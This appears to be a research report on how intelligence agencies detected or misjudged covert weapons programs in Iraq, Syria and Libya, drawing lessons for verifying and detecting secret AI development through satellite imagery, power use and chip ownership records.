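The Butler review, an official British inquiry that reported in July 2004, found the British claim well-founded despite the forgeries, because it rested on other intelligence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999. Jervis (2017) notes in *The mother of all post-mortems* that the British still appear to believe it. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. It found one offer, from a Ugandan businessman in 2001, which Iraq had apparently turned down.

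### Competing explanations

Analysts made different mistakes about the tubes, Curveball, the trucks and the uranium, but all the mistakes pointed toward weapons. That would be unlikely if the mistakes had been independent, so the official inquiries looked for common causes.

Iraq's own history was one reason for the false alarm. Saddam had used chemical weapons and hidden programs from inspectors, and the National Intelligence Council later noted that in 2002 analysts feared another surprise like the one in 1991. The commission considered it reasonable to start from the suspicion that Iraq still had weapons, but it criticized analysts for turning this suspicion into a presumption and wanting proof that Iraq had no weapons. In twelve years the agencies wrote no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons.

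The Senate Intelligence Committee reached a harsher verdict in July 2004, blaming groupthink that had left analysts incapable of considering that Iraq might have disarmed (Los Angeles Times, *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*). The committee also found that the estimate's main judgments either overstated the underlying reports or were unsupported by them (Kerr, 2004, *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*).

The agencies also had very few sources. After the inspectors left in 1998, the CIA had no spy of its own reporting on Iraq's weapons, and in 2001 it had only a handful of Iraqi sources on any subject. Stinson (2004), in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, reports that the Butler review found "serious flaws" in British intelligence too. According to an Acronym Institute summary, the review criticized excessive reliance on Iraqi dissidents and on human sources in general, while the American commission wanted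 more human sources. These criticisms are compatible, because an agency with few sources will be tempted to rely too heavily on each one.

Allied agencies exchanged reports without naming their sources, so several agencies could be relying on the same person when they appeared to confirm each other's conclusions. The broad international agreement that Iraq had weapons was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed.

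Analysts who were short of evidence could have avoided a false alarm by writing that they did not know. Instead, they wrote that they were probably seeing only part of Iraq's effort because Iraq was so good at hiding it. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely "cover story". Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss their reports as disinformation. Neither Iraqi denials nor a lack of evidence could count against their theory that Iraq was hiding weapons programs.

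The inquiries found less evidence that political pressure explained the error. The American commission questioned the analysts involved, and all of them denied changing a judgment because of such pressure. The Heritage Foundation notes that the Senate committee's report contains no evidence of it, and the Butler review found no deliberate distortion by politicians. But analysts may adjust to what their superiors want without noticing, so their denials are weaker evidence against subtle pressure than against direct orders.

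The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compares the October estimate with earlier ones and argues that the change "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence from policymakers. The timing gives this some support. The agencies had already raised their estimate of the biological threat in 2000, before President Bush took office, but that December they still cited a single source and wrote that they could not confirm production. By October 2002 they were highly confident, although their main source was still Curveball and the warnings about him had multiplied. Pressure could explain this growing certainty, but so could repetition, since officials and analysts were reading one report after another about the same trucks.

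The commission itself recorded signs of an unhealthy climate. Analysts knew that American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, so they leaned toward the worst case without telling readers. Some CIA analysts said managers rewarded views that fit the consensus. Two analysts who pushed for corrections after the invasion said they had to leave their unit.

Some critics think that focusing on the analysts excuses the politicians. A political scientist argues in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* that the agencies' errors cannot explain the decision to invade, since the public campaign for war began before anyone wrote the estimate. In FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*, Senator Jay Rockefeller accuses the administration of presenting unsupported intelligence as fact. Both criticisms may be right, but they don't explain why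 the agencies were so confident in private.

Robert Jervis is more sympathetic to the analysts than the inquiries were. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, he argues that, given Saddam's past and current behavior, their inferences were much more plausible than the truth. He thinks better analysis would mainly have lowered the agencies' stated confidence, but would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. He also warns that people judge a process by its result. If the invaders had found weapons, few would have cared that analysts had trusted poor sources or failed to question their assumptions.

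The commission came close to agreeing with Jervis about chemical and biological weapons. It thought that a fuller study of Saddam's political situation would probably not have changed the agencies' conclusions. But Jervis's argument is weaker for the nuclear program. The commission considered the purpose of the tubes a technical question that the agencies could have answered correctly with the facts they had. Without the tubes as evidence, the CIA and DIA would not have judged that Iraq was rebuilding the program, so better analysis could have changed their conclusion.

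Lower confidence would have helped a government deciding whether to go to war, but it would not have improved the score much, because a low-confidence "probably" still counts as a false alarm.

### The inspectors return

Under threat of invasion, Iraq let inspectors back in November 2002. They had much greater powers than the IAEA teams of the 1980s and could visit undeclared sites without warning. The UN team under Hans Blix found a few empty chemical warheads and began destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but it found no active chemical or biological program. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had produced no evidence of a revived nuclear program. He also reported that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the Niger documents were fake. The inspectors withdrew less than two weeks later,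 just before the invasion.

Neither the American nor the British agencies reconsidered their estimates in the last month before the war, even though Iraq was finally cooperating and the inspectors were finding no weapons programs. Jervis finds this puzzling. He suspects that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers had realized the war would happen whatever they wrote, and had stopped doing serious, unbiased work. He thinks the same may be true of the British, but stresses that this is a conjecture.

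The agencies' theory also gave them a reason to discount the inspections. They had judged that Iraq readmitted the inspectors partly because it was confident it could hide its work. The CIA had already claimed in a memorandum that "years of fruitless searches" by earlier inspectors showed how well Iraq had hidden its mobile laboratories. Any laboratory on a truck could be moved before inspectors arrived.

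A search that found nothing should still have lowered confidence that Iraq had hidden weapons. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a country has hidden weapons, and that inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding them if they exist. If the inspectors find nothing, the agency's estimate should fall to 82 percent. With an 80 percent chance of finding them, it should fall to 64 percent. The estimate should stay at 90 percent only if the agency believes the inspectors had no chance of finding weapons, in which case it should have said so before they started.

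### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

The Iraq Survey Group pieced together what had happened from documents and interviews with Iraqi officials. After the Gulf War, Saddam declared some of his weapons to the UN and hid others, expecting weak inspections. When the inspections proved thorough, he ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamel in July 1991 to destroy large numbers of the hidden weapons without telling the UN. Iraq kept poor records of the destruction, so it could not later prove that the weapons had been destroyed.

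Inspectors tried to account for everything Iraq had ever made, and the agencies treated the gaps as possible stockpiles, which was one basis for their estimate of 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent. In 1998 inspectors found an Iraqi document showing that Iraq had fired fewer chemical munitions in its war with Iran than they had believed, and analysts concluded that more might be left. Bad record-keeping could have produced the same gaps even if Iraq was hiding nothing.

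Admitting past lies did not help Iraq either. After Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq handed over documents that made its later declarations more complete, but they also convinced inspectors that their suspicions of concealment had been right and that Iraq might be hiding more.

Saddam wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, which required convincing the world that he had disarmed, but he also wanted Iran to think that he might still have the weapons. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq failed to cooperate fully even when it had nothing incriminating to hide, because thorough inspections would have revealed its weakness. Before the war, one source told American intelligence that Iraq would never admit that it had no such weapons, because doing so would be like suicide in the Middle East.

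Saddam also had little to gain from proving his innocence. Jervis points out that the United States and Britain never tried to assure him that he could stay in power if he disarmed. More inspections would have brought outsiders closer to the truth, but in Jervis's view they could never have shown definitively that Saddam had disarmed.

An accuser can prove that a weapon exists by finding one, but the accused state can prove that none exists only by opening every place where one could be, including military bases and leaders' homes that it may keep closed for other reasons. If an agency is 90 percent sure that a state has weapons, and each search has an even chance of finding them if they exist, it takes eight clean searches to bring the agency's estimate below 5 percent. It would take more if the searches are not independent, because a store that escapes one search may escape the next for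 the same reason.

A spy close to Saddam might not have helped. Probably only six or seven senior officials knew of his decision to halt the programs. When he told his generals in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, they were surprised, and some still believed in March 2003 that he was holding chemical weapons in reserve. If the CIA had recruited one of those generals, he would have sincerely reported that the weapons existed.

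## Reading two detections: Syria's reactor and Libya's centrifuges

The commission that examined the Iraq error found American agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments about Iraq, Arms Control Today reported. It called their work on Libya mostly a success because they had followed a secret centrifuge program there closely enough to help end it in 2003. In 2007, Israeli and American intelligence identified a nuclear reactor that Syria was hiding in the desert. Both programs were years old before agencies understood them, but neither had produced a weapon.

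### Syria's reactor

Around 2001 Syria began building a reactor in a canyon near the Euphrates, close to the town of al-Kibar. It resembled the reactor at Yongbyon where North Korea makes plutonium. Carbon dioxide would have cooled it, and graphite would have slowed the neutrons, allowing it to run on natural uranium. Syria could therefore skip enrichment, on which Iraq had spent billions. In a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A separate reprocessing plant then has to dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium.

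The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists the Yongbyon reactor at 25 megawatts of heat. A reactor of this type makes nearly a gram of plutonium per megawatt each day, so 300 days at full power would yield about 7 kilograms, close to the 8 kilograms the IAEA assumes for a first bomb.

Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on September 6, 2007. Seven months later, American officials explained to reporters what they had known. The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), gives roughly this sequence:

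| Date | Events in Syria | What American agencies knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 1997 | North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians start working together | They held some reports but did not understand them |
| 2001 | Construction begins | The two countries were cooperating on something |
| 2003 | Construction continues | The work was probably nuclear and probably in Syria, at unknown sites |
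| 2005 | Construction continues | There was a joint project somewhere in the Deir ez-Zor region |
| 2005–06 | A cargo from North Korea probably reaches the site (2006) | There was a large unidentified building near the Euphrates |
| Spring 2007 | The reactor is nearly finished | The building was a reactor |
| August 2007 | Workers finish the pump house and pipeline | The reactor could start at any time |

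The agencies worked out the 1997 date only in 2001, when new information helped them make sense of older reports. Analysts had likewise understood the satellite images of Sverdlovsk only after hearing about the anthrax.

### Why satellite images were not enough

Analysts found the Syrian building in satellite images only after other intelligence had narrowed the search to one region. They then went back through older images, but the only good ones showed a building whose exterior was already complete. It had none of the features they would expect of a reactor, such as a massive electricity supply, heavy ventilation or a visible cooling system.

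Syria took several steps to hide the reactor. Once the reactor hall was finished, workers added thin outer walls and a false roof to hide an outline much like that of the Yongbyon reactor. The site lay in a canyon that concealed it from a distance, and a bank of earth blocked the view from the canyon floor. An underground tank was to supply the cooling water. A clear satellite image taken early in construction might have revealed the reactor, but nobody had a reason to take one.

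Photographs from a Syrian official's computer settled the question. Makovsky (2012), in *The Silent Strike*, writes that in March 2007 agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. Othman was in the city for an IAEA board meeting. The agents copied the contents of his computer and left within an hour. According to Ynet, they obtained about three dozen color photographs taken inside the reactor building. The Jerusalem Post reports instead that agents planted spyware on a computer in a hotel and obtained hundreds of photographs. American officials said only that they had dozens of photographs, and refused to explain how they got them.

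Some of the photographs showed the top of the reactor vessel before workers poured the concrete. The vertical tubes for control rods and fuel were arranged much as they are at Yongbyon. Other photographs showed the vessel's steel lining and the building before Syria disguised it.

Because the photographs could have been fakes or shown another building, analysts compared them with the satellite images, matching windows, doors and holes in the walls. They could trace a ventilation duct from a room inside, through a window, to where it appeared in an overhead image. This was a much better test than Curveball's story had received, because it checked the details against an independent source.

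Syria's cleanup after the air strike provided further confirmation. Syria covered the ruins with tarpaulins, did much of the clearing at night and blew up what was left on October 10. The demolition exposed the heavy concrete structures around the reactor, where the photographs had shown them. Syria then buried the remains and put up a new building on top. President Bashar al-Assad told a newspaper that Israel had hit "a military site under construction", as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reported.

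### A reactor without a known weapons program

The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that the agency had high confidence both that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for a decade. It had medium confidence that North Koreans had helped build this reactor, and low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons program.

To build a plutonium bomb, Syria needed uranium fuel for the reactor, a plant to reprocess the spent fuel and people who could design the weapon, as well as the reactor itself. At the 2008 briefing, the officials said there was no reprocessing plant near al-Kibar. When a reporter asked where the uranium would have come from, they declined to answer. Another reporter objected that the reactor made no sense without reprocessing, and one of the officials agreed.

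They believed the reactor was for weapons anyway, because they could think of no other use for it. It had no power lines or equipment for generating electricity, and it was less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had. They also considered whether North Korea was making plutonium for itself in Syria, but decided it was probably building the reactor for money.

This argument by elimination is only as good as its list of alternatives. In the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes, the list included a rocket that fitted the tubes exactly. The officials had no such rival explanation for the Syrian reactor, so their conclusion was much better founded. They gave it low confidence because they had seen no direct evidence of the other steps. One official said the label described how much evidence there was, not whether they were "more or less sure."

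Suppose an analyst is 99 percent sure that a building is a reactor, and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a secretly built reactor of this kind is for weapons. The chance of a weapons program is then about 89 percent. An analyst with no direct evidence of such a program might still give the judgment low confidence, and a president could easily take "low confidence" to mean "probably not". Arms Control Wonk (2011), citing a participant in the meetings, reports that Hayden stressed how uncertain the fourth judgment was. But on the day of the 2008 briefing, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

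Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb the reactor, but Bush refused. In his memoir, quoted by Ynet, Bush recalls telling Olmert that he could not justify an attack "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program." According to The Jerusalem Post's *Book excerpt*, Hayden had said he could not find the team that would build the warhead, and Olmert replied that it might be hidden inside Syria's military research center.

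Bush refused partly because of the low confidence and partly because he feared the reaction if the United States bombed a country without warning or a public justification. The JC's *Assad has no atomic bomb*, drawing on a memoir by Elliott Abrams, a White House official at the time, says that Vice President Dick Cheney was the only adviser who favored an American strike when they met with Bush on June 17, 2007. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian reactor* links Bush's reluctance to his administration's misuse of intelligence before the Iraq war. The United States proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force, and Israel acted alone.

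Both governments accepted that the building was a reactor. Bush wanted proof that it was part of a weapons program before using force. The lack of that proof mattered much less to Olmert, who regarded any Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to Israel's existence.

### What inspectors found by 2026

The IAEA took far longer than the intelligence agencies to reach a firm conclusion. Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026) reports that Syria refused the inspectors' first request to see the bombed site in 2008. It allowed one inspection later that year, according to The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past*, and then obstructed the inquiry. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the UN Security Council.

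Inspectors made little further progress until 2024, when Assad let them take samples at three places they had linked to the reactor. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that they found uranium that came from human activity. The Jerusalem Post adds that one of the three places had many particles of chemically processed natural uranium.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the sites. In a letter of July 17, 2026, it told the IAEA about a store of nuclear material that Syria had never declared. Inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach it, IAEA director Rafael Grossi said (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) adds that 55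 tonnes of it were in fuel rods and that Syria had made the fuel itself. The IAEA confirmed that the bombed building had been an unfinished reactor, and on September 9 its board closed the investigation.

The find resolves the question about fuel that officials declined to answer in 2008. A reactor of Yongbyon's type holds about 50 tonnes of uranium, so Syria had made enough rods to fill one. Outsiders had suspected something like this for years. In January 2013, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) discussed a report that Syria might be holding 50 tonnes of undeclared uranium metal.

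Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) says the IAEA linked one of the three related sites to "planned reprocessing activities". This evidence makes a weapons purpose more likely than it seemed in 2007, because a reactor with no electrical equipment and a plan to extract plutonium has hardly any civilian use. Grossi said the design was very efficient at producing material for weapons, but that "intentions cannot be judged".

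Much about the program remains unknown. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, said the report did not explain the full extent of the reprocessing project or of North Korea's role (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). Britain told the IAEA's board that it still wanted to know where the uranium had come from (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*).

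The store also shows that an agency may learn little from watching a site it has already found. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel had monitored the site for two years and bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell. When American officials raised the matter, members of the new Syrian government said they had not known about the material. In summer 2026 the Israelis saw movement near the site but could not tell its purpose. They suspected that the Syrians were trying to get at the uranium, perhaps with Turkish help. The United States asked Israel to hold off and brought in the inspectors.

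### Scoring the Syrian case

The table below grades the American position just before the air strike.

| Line | The judgment in summer 2007 | What later evidence showed | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Syria is secretly building a reactor | It was | Right |
| Purpose | Plutonium for weapons, with low confidence | A suitable design and planned reprocessing, but no known weapons team | Probably right |
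| Scale | A reactor about the size of Yongbyon's | The reactor, a fuel plant and 73 tonnes of uranium | Partly right |
| Sites | Al-Kibar | Al-Kibar, three related places and the store | Partly right |
| Progress | Ready to start within weeks or months | Almost complete, with enough fuel rods made at some point | Right |

The marks for scale and sites rest on what officials said in public. They may have known more than they were willing to discuss.

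The photographs were the decisive source, and detection came about six years after construction began. The agencies had known of some kind of nuclear cooperation since 2003, but what they knew was too vague to act on.

People disagree about whether finding the reactor counts as an intelligence success. Brookings calls it a dramatic demonstration of one. Robert Gates, who was defense secretary at the time, later called it "a significant failure" of American intelligence in a memoir quoted by All Israel News. Gates has the stronger case on timing. The photographs arrived when more than 90 percent of the construction period had passed, which left Israel only a few months to bomb the reactor before it could start and bombing would scatter radioactive material. But Syria was still much further from a bomb than from a working reactor, because it would have had to run the reactor for about a year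 and then extract the plutonium.

### Libya and the Khan network

Libya's program depended on a private business in nuclear equipment founded by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Khan had worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor in the 1970s, taken designs home and led Pakistan's enrichment program. He later sold the same technology to other states. Middlemen in Dubai took orders and disguised shipments. Workshops in several countries made the parts, and a factory in Malaysia produced centrifuge components for Libya. The Robb-Silberman commission's chapter on Libya, *Case Study*, describes the network as "one-stop shopping" because a customer could get centrifuges, information about weapons and introductions to other suppliers from the same people.

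This was useful to a country with little industry of its own, but it gave foreign agencies a target outside Libya. An agency with a source inside the network could learn what several customers were buying without recruiting anyone in their governments. By 2000, American agencies had learned that the network was shipping centrifuge technology to Libya. They later found out it had also sold Libya a nuclear weapon design. The commission credits this to what CIA director George Tenet called "operational daring", but leaves out the details because they are classified. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who worked for the network, said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had passed information to the CIA.

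In October 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a German-owned cargo ship bound for Libya, to the Italian port of Taranto. American and British intelligence had tracked its cargo of centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia. The seizure gave the United States and Britain proof of Libya's secret enrichment program while they were already holding secret talks with Libya about its weapons.

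On December 19, 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programs and let inspectors in. The United States soon flew out centrifuges, weapon designs, uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges enrich) and a plant for converting uranium.

### What agencies had right and wrong about Libya

Libya's decision allowed the commission to compare what the agencies had written before December 2003 with what inspectors then found. The agencies had been right about most of the nuclear equipment and material and had identified key people in the program. They had known since the 1980s that Libya had bought yellowcake from Niger in 1978, though they slightly underestimated how much. Some findings surprised them, but the public version of the chapter does not describe these.

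Intelligence analysts overestimated what Libya could do with its purchases. In 1999 they estimated that Libya could have a bomb by 2015 at the earliest. In 2001 they moved that date up to 2007, assuming that Libya would have foreign help. The inspections showed that 2007 was unrealistic. Libya told the IAEA that it had ordered 10,000 centrifuges, but it had finished installing only one test group, of nine machines.

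Before 1999, analysts regarded Libya as incompetent. It lacked advanced industry and trained scientists, and sanctions kept it from buying complete weapons systems. Analysts reconsidered when reports of new purchases arrived, and the commission praises them for it. But they then assumed something close to the worst case. With the new intelligence, they understood better what Libya was buying but predicted less accurately when it might have a bomb.

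The commission calls this a basic analytical error, since a state that can buy the parts may be unable to make them work. It found that analysts made the error because many had no training in judging a country's scientific and industrial base, and because they received far more reports about purchases than about anything else, so purchases may have dominated their thinking. The estimates made matters worse by giving only the date when Libya "could" finish a warhead, not when it probably would.

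The record on other weapons is more mixed:

| Weapons | The judgment before December 2003 | What Libya declared or inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Mustard gas | At most about 100 tons | About 24 tons |
| Bombs for chemical agents | About 1,000 of the 250-kilogram type | More than 3,500 unfilled munitions of several types |
| Biological weapons | At least a small research program | No confirmation; every suspect site had a civilian use |
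| Missiles | Weak domestic program, work to extend the range of Scuds | Generally confirmed |

The judgment on biological weapons may have been another false alarm. One Libyan official said that Qaddafi had ended the program before 1993, while it was still at the planning stage. Agencies had reported signs of renewed activity around 2000, including purchases of dual-use equipment. Neither the declarations nor the inspections settled who was right. After rebels overthrew Qaddafi in 2011, the new government declared a small stock of mustard gas, some of it already in artillery shells, that Libya had withheld in 2003.

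On the nuclear program alone, the score sheet looks like this:

| Line | The agencies' judgment before December 2003 | What inspectors found | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A secret nuclear weapons program | There was one | Right |
| Purpose | Enriched uranium for a bomb | The same, with weapon designs | Right |
| Scale | A detailed list of equipment and material | Mostly as listed, with some surprises | Mostly right |
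| Sites | No list in the released text | Several sites | Cannot be scored |
| Progress | A bomb as early as 2007 | No realistic prospect of one by then | Wrong |

The decisive intelligence came from penetrating the Khan network. Libya later told the IAEA that it had decided in 1995 to revive its nuclear work and had received its first centrifuges in 1997. Detection therefore came about five years after the decision and three years after the first deliveries.

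### Why Libya gave up

Tenet argued in 2004 that intelligence "was the key that opened the door" to Libya's programs. Tobey (2017) agrees in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, an article in the CIA's journal. The commission also calls the seizure of the ship's cargo a critical factor. Once the parts had been seized, Libya could hardly go on denying that it had an enrichment program.

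Others give more weight to sanctions. Qaddafi had been trying to end Libya's isolation since the late 1990s, and in 1999 he handed over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. American officials who met secretly with Libyan representatives that year have said Libya was already offering to give up its chemical weapons. The UN lifted its sanctions in September 2003, but the United States would not lift its own while Libya had forbidden weapons. The CIA's political analysts thought renouncing the weapons would be a natural next step for Qaddafi, and in July 2003 a CIA team that tests unusual hypotheses wrote a paper on the possibility.

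Supporters of the Iraq war point to the timing of Libya's decision to give up its weapons programs. Libya approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the invasion, and announced the decision six days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. Fear of being invaded next is a plausible motive, but it cannot explain the offers Libya made in 1999.

The talks began about seven months before the seizure of the parts, so the seizure cannot have started them. But Libya was still importing centrifuge parts in October, which suggests that it had not yet decided to give up the program, although the shipment may have been an old order that nobody canceled. The first team of American and British experts visited later that month. Most likely, Qaddafi wanted sanctions lifted, the war made delay look riskier, and good intelligence made a partial confession unworkable. The commission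 notes that the program's poor progress also made it easier to give up. There is not enough evidence to say how much the war contributed.

### What the two cases have in common

Both programs relied on foreigners who traveled, shipped goods and dealt with other people, and neither state could fully control what these partners revealed. North Korean nuclear officials visited Syria repeatedly before construction began, and agencies noticed these contacts years before they knew about the building. Libya's supplier had other customers and a scattered workforce, which gave agencies more chances to find a source.

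This seems to conflict with Bollfrass's finding that agencies did worse on programs that relied on imports. Iraq bought equipment all over the world in the 1980s, but the purchases did not lead anyone to its calutrons. The difference may be the kind of access agencies had. They saw only parts of Iraq's buying network, and only from outside. For Libya, they had a source within the supplier's organization, and for Syria, the Mossad had a senior official's files. Agencies could tell from purchases that something was going on, but they needed inside access to find out what it was.

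American agencies also had help from allies. Israel supplied the photographs of al-Kibar, and Britain took part in the operation against Khan's network. Intelligence sharing worked better in 2007 than before the Iraq war because American analysts had the photographs themselves and could check them.

The agencies treated missing evidence in opposite ways. In Libya they saw purchases and assumed that a working program would follow. When they found a nearly finished reactor in Syria, they kept the evidence for it separate from their inference about a bomb. Officials attributed this to lessons from earlier experience. The approach used in Syria produced the more accurate record, but it also gave Bush a reason to wait, and Syria might have started the reactor while he waited.

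### The five cases together

The table compares the marks. Each estimate is graded as of the date shown, and the Libyan row covers only the nuclear program.

| Case | Existence | Purpose | Scale | Sites | Progress | Decisive source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat (end of 1985) | Right | Partly right | Missed | Partly right | Roughly right | A defector, Pasechnik | About 16 years |
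| Iraq (January 1991) | Right | Right | Far too low | Mostly missed | Too low | Probably a defector, then captured documents | About 10 years |
| Iraq (October 2002) | False alarm | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Aluminum tubes, Curveball, images of trucks | None, since there was no program |
| Syria (summer 2007) | Right | Probably right | Partly right | Partly right | Right | Photographs from inside the building | About 6 years |
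| Libya (before December 2003) | Right | Right | Mostly right | Cannot be scored | Wrong | A source in the Khan network | About 3–5 years |

The agencies were right that all four real programs existed, but this result depends on the date chosen for each program. In 2004, they would have said that Syria was probably cooperating with North Korea on some nuclear work at unknown locations. That would have been correct on existence but left the other four lines almost blank. The Syrian and Libyan rows look good partly because they describe what agencies knew at the end of a long search, just before the outcome became public. The Biopreparat row describes what they knew four years before the decisive defector arrived.

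In all four real programs, the decisive evidence came from people, papers or computers inside the program or its supply network. Satellite images helped analysts check that evidence in Syria and Iraq, but images alone did not identify any of the programs. They contributed more directly to the false alarm of 2002, when analysts had pictures of trucks but no reliable source who could explain them.

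The lag before detection shortened from about 16 years for Biopreparat to about six for Syria and three to five for Libya. Agencies may have improved, but the later programs were also easier to detect. Syria needed North Korean engineers, and Libya bought nearly everything from one network. The Soviet Union staffed Biopreparat with its own scientists, very few of whom could travel abroad.

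## Deciding which lessons carry over to covert agent development

Eight features of covert weapons programs affected how easily intelligence agencies found the programs. AI agent development differs on nearly all eight, mostly in ways that help a violator hide.

| Feature | Case that shows its effect | Finding secret agent development |
|---|---|---|
| Physical footprint | Iraq's calutron plant at Tarmiya, with its enormous power supply | Harder, except for large training runs |
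| Special materials | Iran, where samples from three sites contained processed uranium | Harder, because computing leaves no residue |
| Number of people | Biopreparat, which the director of one of its institutes exposed | Harder, especially once AI does the research |
| Foreign suppliers | Libya, which relied on a network that foreign agencies had penetrated | Easier for new chips, little help with chips already sold |
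| Legitimate cover | Biopreparat, which also made medicines | Harder than for a reactor, similar to biology |
| Visible final test | India, which tested a nuclear device in 1974 | Harder, though a test comes too late for early warning |
| Ease of copying | Libya, which had centrifuge designs but only nine installed machines | Harder |
| Inspectors' rights | Iraq, before and after 1991 | Harder, because no AI inspectorate exists |

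No weapon test exposed any of the four real programs, so agencies lose little from the lack of an equivalent test in AI development. Insiders and suppliers provided most of the decisive evidence, so differences in what they can reveal about AI development matter much more.

### What satellites and chip records can find

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips. From outside, it differs from other buildings mainly in how much electricity it uses and how much heat it gives off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, work out how small a data center can be before these signs disappear. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

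| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Can satellites pick it out if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly yes |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | Much less often |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No |

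A cluster of 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside a building that small stands out. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold of 10,000 rests on a single analysis. Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognize data centers, and it found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may have methods that find smaller sites.

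Electricity records have similar limits. Between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide probably use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for an agency to examine one by one. But roughly 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, as do many ordinary businesses. Large loads can also come from cryptocurrency mines. The United States has at least 137 of these, some as large as 500 megawatts, and they run day and night as AI data centers do. An agency that suspected every large, steady load would raise many false alarms.

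These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a cluster of 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000. The Syrian case supports their caution. A reactor like the one at Yongbyon produces about 25 megawatts of heat, roughly the same as 25,000 H100s, and Syria had arranged to cool its copy without any equipment that analysts could recognize from above. But the Syrian reactor never ran, so nobody knows whether its heat would have revealed it.

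Agencies can also trace who owns AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but a loose one, because it is ten times the size they consider difficult to hide.

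Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. Epoch AI has traced only about 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites. A company that openly owns a million chips can still use some of them for forbidden work.

### Large training runs and small experiments

The most capable AI models have needed enormous amounts of computing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that developers spend heavily on it because more computing has reliably produced better models. A training run at that scale occupies thousands of chips, often for months, in buildings that satellites can find. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls such a run a reasonably visible industrial event that produces evidence before the model is finished.

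Research into better methods can require much less hardware. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at 36 improvements used to pretrain two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Barnett worked out from the original papers how much hardware the researchers had used to develop each improvement. About half of the improvements would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, which fit in a single server. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used eight older chips with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

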